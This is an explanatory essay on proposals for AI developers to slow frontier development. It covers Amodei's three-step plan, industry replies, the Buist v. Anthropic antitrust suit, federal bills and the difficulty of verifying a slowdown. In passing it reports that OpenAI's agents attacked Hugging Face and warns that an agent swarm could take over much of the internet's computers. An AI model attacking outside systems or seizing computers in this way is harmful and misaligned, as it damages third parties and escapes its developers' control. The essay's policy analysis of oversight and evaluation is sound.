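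A third developer that hasn't signed faces no penalty. In the table, a developer that proceeds adds 1 to its own result and takes 3 from its rival's. If an outsider proceeds and takes 3 from each of the two members, they get 0 for holding back. The outsider gets 4, so it has no reason to join them for 3. Whether the members should keep their agreement depends on how the damage from several developers combines.

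| If the outsider proceeds | Each member's result if both hold back | Each member's result if both proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer that proceeds does more damage | 0 | −2 |
| One developer does all the damage | 0 | 1 |

The first row applies to accidents, since each hastily tested model is one more that could go wrong. The members should then keep the agreement, which is still worth 2 to each of them, as it was without the outsider, although the outsider leaves each of them 3 worse off whether or not they keep it. The second row applies to a race in which the first company to launch wins most of the customers. In that case the members would do better to give up the agreement.

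Two petrol station owners deciding whether to fix prices are in the same position as the two developers. Holding back corresponds to keeping the price high, and proceeding corresponds to undercutting the other station. An agreement with a penalty for cheating would give each owner a payoff of 3. Competition law exists to prevent such agreements because they make drivers pay more, a harm that the table leaves out.

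Negotiations between developers also exclude people the agreements affect, but those people's interests are mixed. A subscriber may get a weaker chatbot than competition would have given her, but she may also escape a cyberattack that a hastily released model would have made possible. Pace agreements are a hard case for the law because a judge can't tell from the structure of an agreement between rivals to compete less which effect is larger.

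### Earlier proposals

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading developers did not pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers far more, so extra time would now be useful.

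In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped its promise to pause development if its own safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. As the table shows, a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, which explains the change. But a promise to pause only when ahead is weakest in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut their safety tests.

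In June Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company gave few details but pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading developers would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had complied.

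Employees of leading developers signed a letter in July that acknowledged the problem in the table, "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because developers were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei sees unreleased models, but the essay doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast.

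His plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each developer alone | Give outside experts lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check safety practices, examine training and report incidents |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress |
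| Global coordination | The US and other democracies, with authoritarian governments | Seek limits that each side can verify |

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators matter for the other steps too, because a breach can't be penalised unless someone detects it.

The second step is the pace agreement itself. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests it could take the form of capability checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into software by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer trained it further. Developers could also limit their computing power, the structure of their training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI.

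Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he has in mind: better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

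### The replies, the talks and the accord

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that developers should "pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

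Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a new model but do little about recursive self-improvement, because a developer could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

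On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Business Today reports that Altman told employees the three companies would have to create their planned standards body without relying on the US government to lead.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. In terms of the table, the accord might make a breach of a limit on pace easier to detect, but it sets no such limit and no penalty.

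### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describing what Anthropic had done on its own. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more.

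Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a regulator could extend.

If a model could build a better successor in ten days without human help, a developer could go through 36 generations in a year. A 90-day wait after each one would limit the developer to four a year and give people time to study each model before it helped build another. The wait would slow development far less while humans still do much of the work, since they could carry on without the new model.

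The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a federal law. Developers would also have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The authorities could block a model's training or release if its safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

OpenAI replied within hours. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Amodei's waiting period instead limits how fast models improve, so developers who wanted a common rule would first have to agree on whether to measure a model's intelligence or its rate of improvement.

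Google, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. It quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would cut that lead by nearly half.

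### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs filed the lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, long before these details were public. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They are seeking an injunction and damages of three times their losses.

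The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less than it would otherwise be, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies could owe triple that, or $360 million.

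The plaintiffs object that a private agreement "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the coordination began with the July letter, and they treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. They also argue that the companies' comments about antitrust law show that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one.

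That inference is weak. A company that asks for permission may just be cautious, and Altman may have meant work that needs no permission, such as admitting evaluators. The July letter doesn't prove much either, since employees who sign a letter don't necessarily commit their employer to anything.

The plaintiffs also have to show what the companies agreed to. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, an antitrust complaint has to include facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Public replies to a public proposal are better evidence than most plaintiffs have at this stage. But "pace the frontier" doesn't specify a date, a model or an amount of computing power, and Musk said research would probably not slow at all. The weeks of private talks may matter more, and the plaintiffs can demand documents about them if the judge lets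 the case proceed.

Loss would be harder to prove than agreement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Google's releases suggest that it hadn't slowed either. OpenAI did pause some training, but it had its own reason to, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if the plaintiffs proved a slowdown, they would still have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without it. An injunction is easier to get in this respect, because it requires only a threatened loss.

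The court appears not to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026. The suit can still affect behaviour before a ruling, because lawyers at the four companies now have good reason to keep executives from discussing pace in public.

### How a court might judge an agreement

Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pace agreement as a restriction on output and condemn it without applying the rule of reason. Good motives may not protect the developers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers who had jointly refused to take poor defendants' cases until their fees rose, although the lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence.

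An agreement has a better chance if the delay is a necessary part of some lawful joint project. Suppose two developers jointly test whether their new models can break into hospital networks, and agree that neither will release its model during the three weeks of testing. The delay makes the test useful. An agreement to release nothing for six months, with no joint work, would have a weaker case because the delay would not be part of any project.

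American lawyers call a restriction of the first kind ancillary. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia, who can also sue, argued for keeping this rule strict in a joint comment to the federal agencies. They said a restriction doesn't qualify merely because it accompanies a lawful project, and they opposed special exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

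| Measure | Do competitors have to agree? | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer admits evaluators or delays its own model | No | Low |
| Developers wait for the result of a joint safety test | Yes | Moderate, and lower if the wait is short and necessary |
| Developers set common checkpoints for further training | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Developers all postpone their next models or cap their computing power | Yes | High |
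| A statute makes every developer wait | No | Low for developers that simply obey it |

### The debate over an exemption

Amodei wants the government to mediate conversations between developers, or at least to allow them. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The request is sensible if he means conversations about limits on training, which carry real legal risk. But a waiver for conversations might not cover an agreement that came out of them. According to Law360, the companies have also sought a broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

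Lehane believes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can work together on safety without any waiver. He is probably right about tests, warnings and evaluators, but his case is weaker if the work includes deciding together when to train the next model.

Critics oppose an antitrust exemption for the developers for different reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the largest companies to keep challengers out. Lina Khan, his predecessor, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous or defective products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, the former antitrust chief, who argued that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is another opponent. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers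 Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share the worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

Kanter doesn't fully answer Amodei's argument. A developer can make its own product safer but can't slow its rivals, and the table shows what it may lose by slowing down alone. Khan's point has a similar limit. Liability for a defective product gives a developer a reason to be careful, but a company that expects to lose the whole market in the spring may accept the risk of a lawsuit the following year.

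Ferguson's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because a leading company would gain from a rule that fixed everyone's position, whatever it believed about the danger. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November disagreed more about what should replace the exemption than about the exemption itself. One wanted binding rules on AI set in advance, because the developers' incentives don't lead them to protect the public. Another thought a standard-setting body could work under present law. A third objected to any attempt to weigh safety against lost competition, since the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers' society may forbid it and antitrust officials have no expertise in it. That expert preferred guidance to a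 statute because guidance is easier to update as the technology changes. At least one was willing to accept an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without clear limits would gradually spread.

### Guidance and existing powers

In February the Justice Department and FTC announced a public inquiry on guidance (*Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*), but its listed subjects don't include agreements on pace. The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December. Mondaq mentions reports that the Justice Department is considering an update, and warns that the 2014 statement on cyber threats doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate capabilities or release dates. AI Central notes one proposal for a safety zone covering research partners with up to 25% of a market, which would help the largest developers little.

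Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks current law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act fits a pace agreement better than most. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies. But the section was written to increase production, so officials would have to explain how making something more slowly served national defence.

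The government would have even more trouble imposing a pace by order. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that no existing statute mentions training runs or limits on capability. The most likely legal bases for an order are the Defense Production Act and an emergency law on international trade. The Supreme Court has ruled that the trade law doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs, partly because no earlier president had used it that way, and no president has used either law to control the pace of a technology's development.

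### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

A new statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a legal duty don't have to agree with each other. It would also bind a third American developer that refused to join an agreement. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried the shorter route of an exemption.

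The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says it would require developers of the most capable models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, explains that the government would license competing reviewers and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate.

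The bill doesn't set a pace. A developer could train as fast as it liked if it dealt adequately with catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That would be closer to Amodei's proposal that the authorities be able to stop a training run.

Saxena also describes a dispute over state laws. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the rules.

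In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package that might include it. On 30 November Amodei was still asking Congress to legislate. Other bills are competing for legislative time. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a Senate bill for testing models before deployment and a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems.

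### Checking that a developer has slowed down

Anthropic's delay shows how hard verification is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training begins. The company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because companies can be sued for false statements to investors, but it doesn't confirm the dates.

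The 14-day rule is harder still to check. Suppose an Anthropic engineer uses a new model on the third day to find errors in a training program. If the errors made the last model deceptive, finding them is safety work, but fixing them may also make the next model more capable. Anthropic decides for itself whether such work counts as safety or capabilities work.

Embedded evaluators could help with both problems. With access to records of computing use, they could see when a large run started and what a new model was doing during its waiting period. They could then tell other developers only whether a company had kept its commitment. This would also reduce the antitrust risk, since competitors wouldn't exchange training dates. But an organisation with staff inside several developers would know all their plans, so it would need strict rules about what those staff could tell each other.

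The evaluators have started work at Anthropic, though perhaps with less access than Amodei's first essay suggested. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says developers have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on bad findings.

The evaluators' independence is a separate difficulty, because an AI developer chose to admit them and could decline to renew the arrangement. A bank that dislikes its supervisors' findings can't remove them, since their authority comes from law. When Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's agents, they softened some of their wording, partly to avoid putting off other companies. A statute could let evaluators stay whether or not the developer liked their reports, and provide for them to be paid from a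 common fund.

Even honest evaluators might measure the wrong thing. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, and UA.News reports that Amodei admitted these would recover some of the lost time. If a small experiment reveals a way to train models with half the computing power, a developer that waits six weeks could still finish by its original date.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

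A pace agreement could protect the companies already ahead. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science advisory council, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The leading models use about a hundred times as many. Sacks said a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would presumably face the full set of rules.

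If Sacks describes the lobbying correctly, the threshold is too low for a law about frontier models, and Amodei's own essay applies his principles to companies with models at or near the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁷ operations would exempt most start-ups, but it would become less useful as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. A test of what a model can do would therefore be a better trigger.

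The timing is also a reason for suspicion. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest stock-market flotation in history. Eleven days later its chief executive asked Congress to slow the whole industry, just as Google was catching up. But Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with sincere concern as well as self-interest. It delayed its own training first, which risked its lead, while continuing to release products.

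An agreement to slow down is more suspect when one developer owns part of another. AI Central reports that Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, holds about 27% of OpenAI. A company with a large stake in a rival loses less when the rival wins customers, so it has less reason to race. That could make a pace agreement easier to keep, but a shared interest in weaker competition also makes price cartels easier to keep.

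People would still object if officials made the decision instead of companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had given much thought to controlling AI but none to controlling the regulators who could switch it off. Le Pogam also feared that large companies would write the rules because they can afford the lawyers. Requiring officials to give public reasons for each order and allowing a quick appeal to a court would partly address these objections.

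### Washington and Beijing

Every legal route to a binding pace agreement needs help from the US government, but President Trump has called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's attempts to slow development. His administration has nevertheless negotiated voluntary standards with developers and signed the September accord, and Bloomberg reported in July that it was considering an independent body to check models' safety. The White House may therefore accept more inspection while continuing to oppose any limit on speed.

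Chinese developers are the most important ones outside the agreements. Amodei thinks the leading American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each waiting period delayed American developers by its full length, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead, and six waits of 60 days would use up a twelve-month one. This is the worst case, because developers could keep working on the next model during each wait.

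Amodei would protect the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips while the US seeks cooperation on safety. These aims conflict to some extent, because China has little reason to accept limits designed to keep it behind. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared his plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other about an accident like the one at Hugging Face, but not to check how fast the other is training its models.
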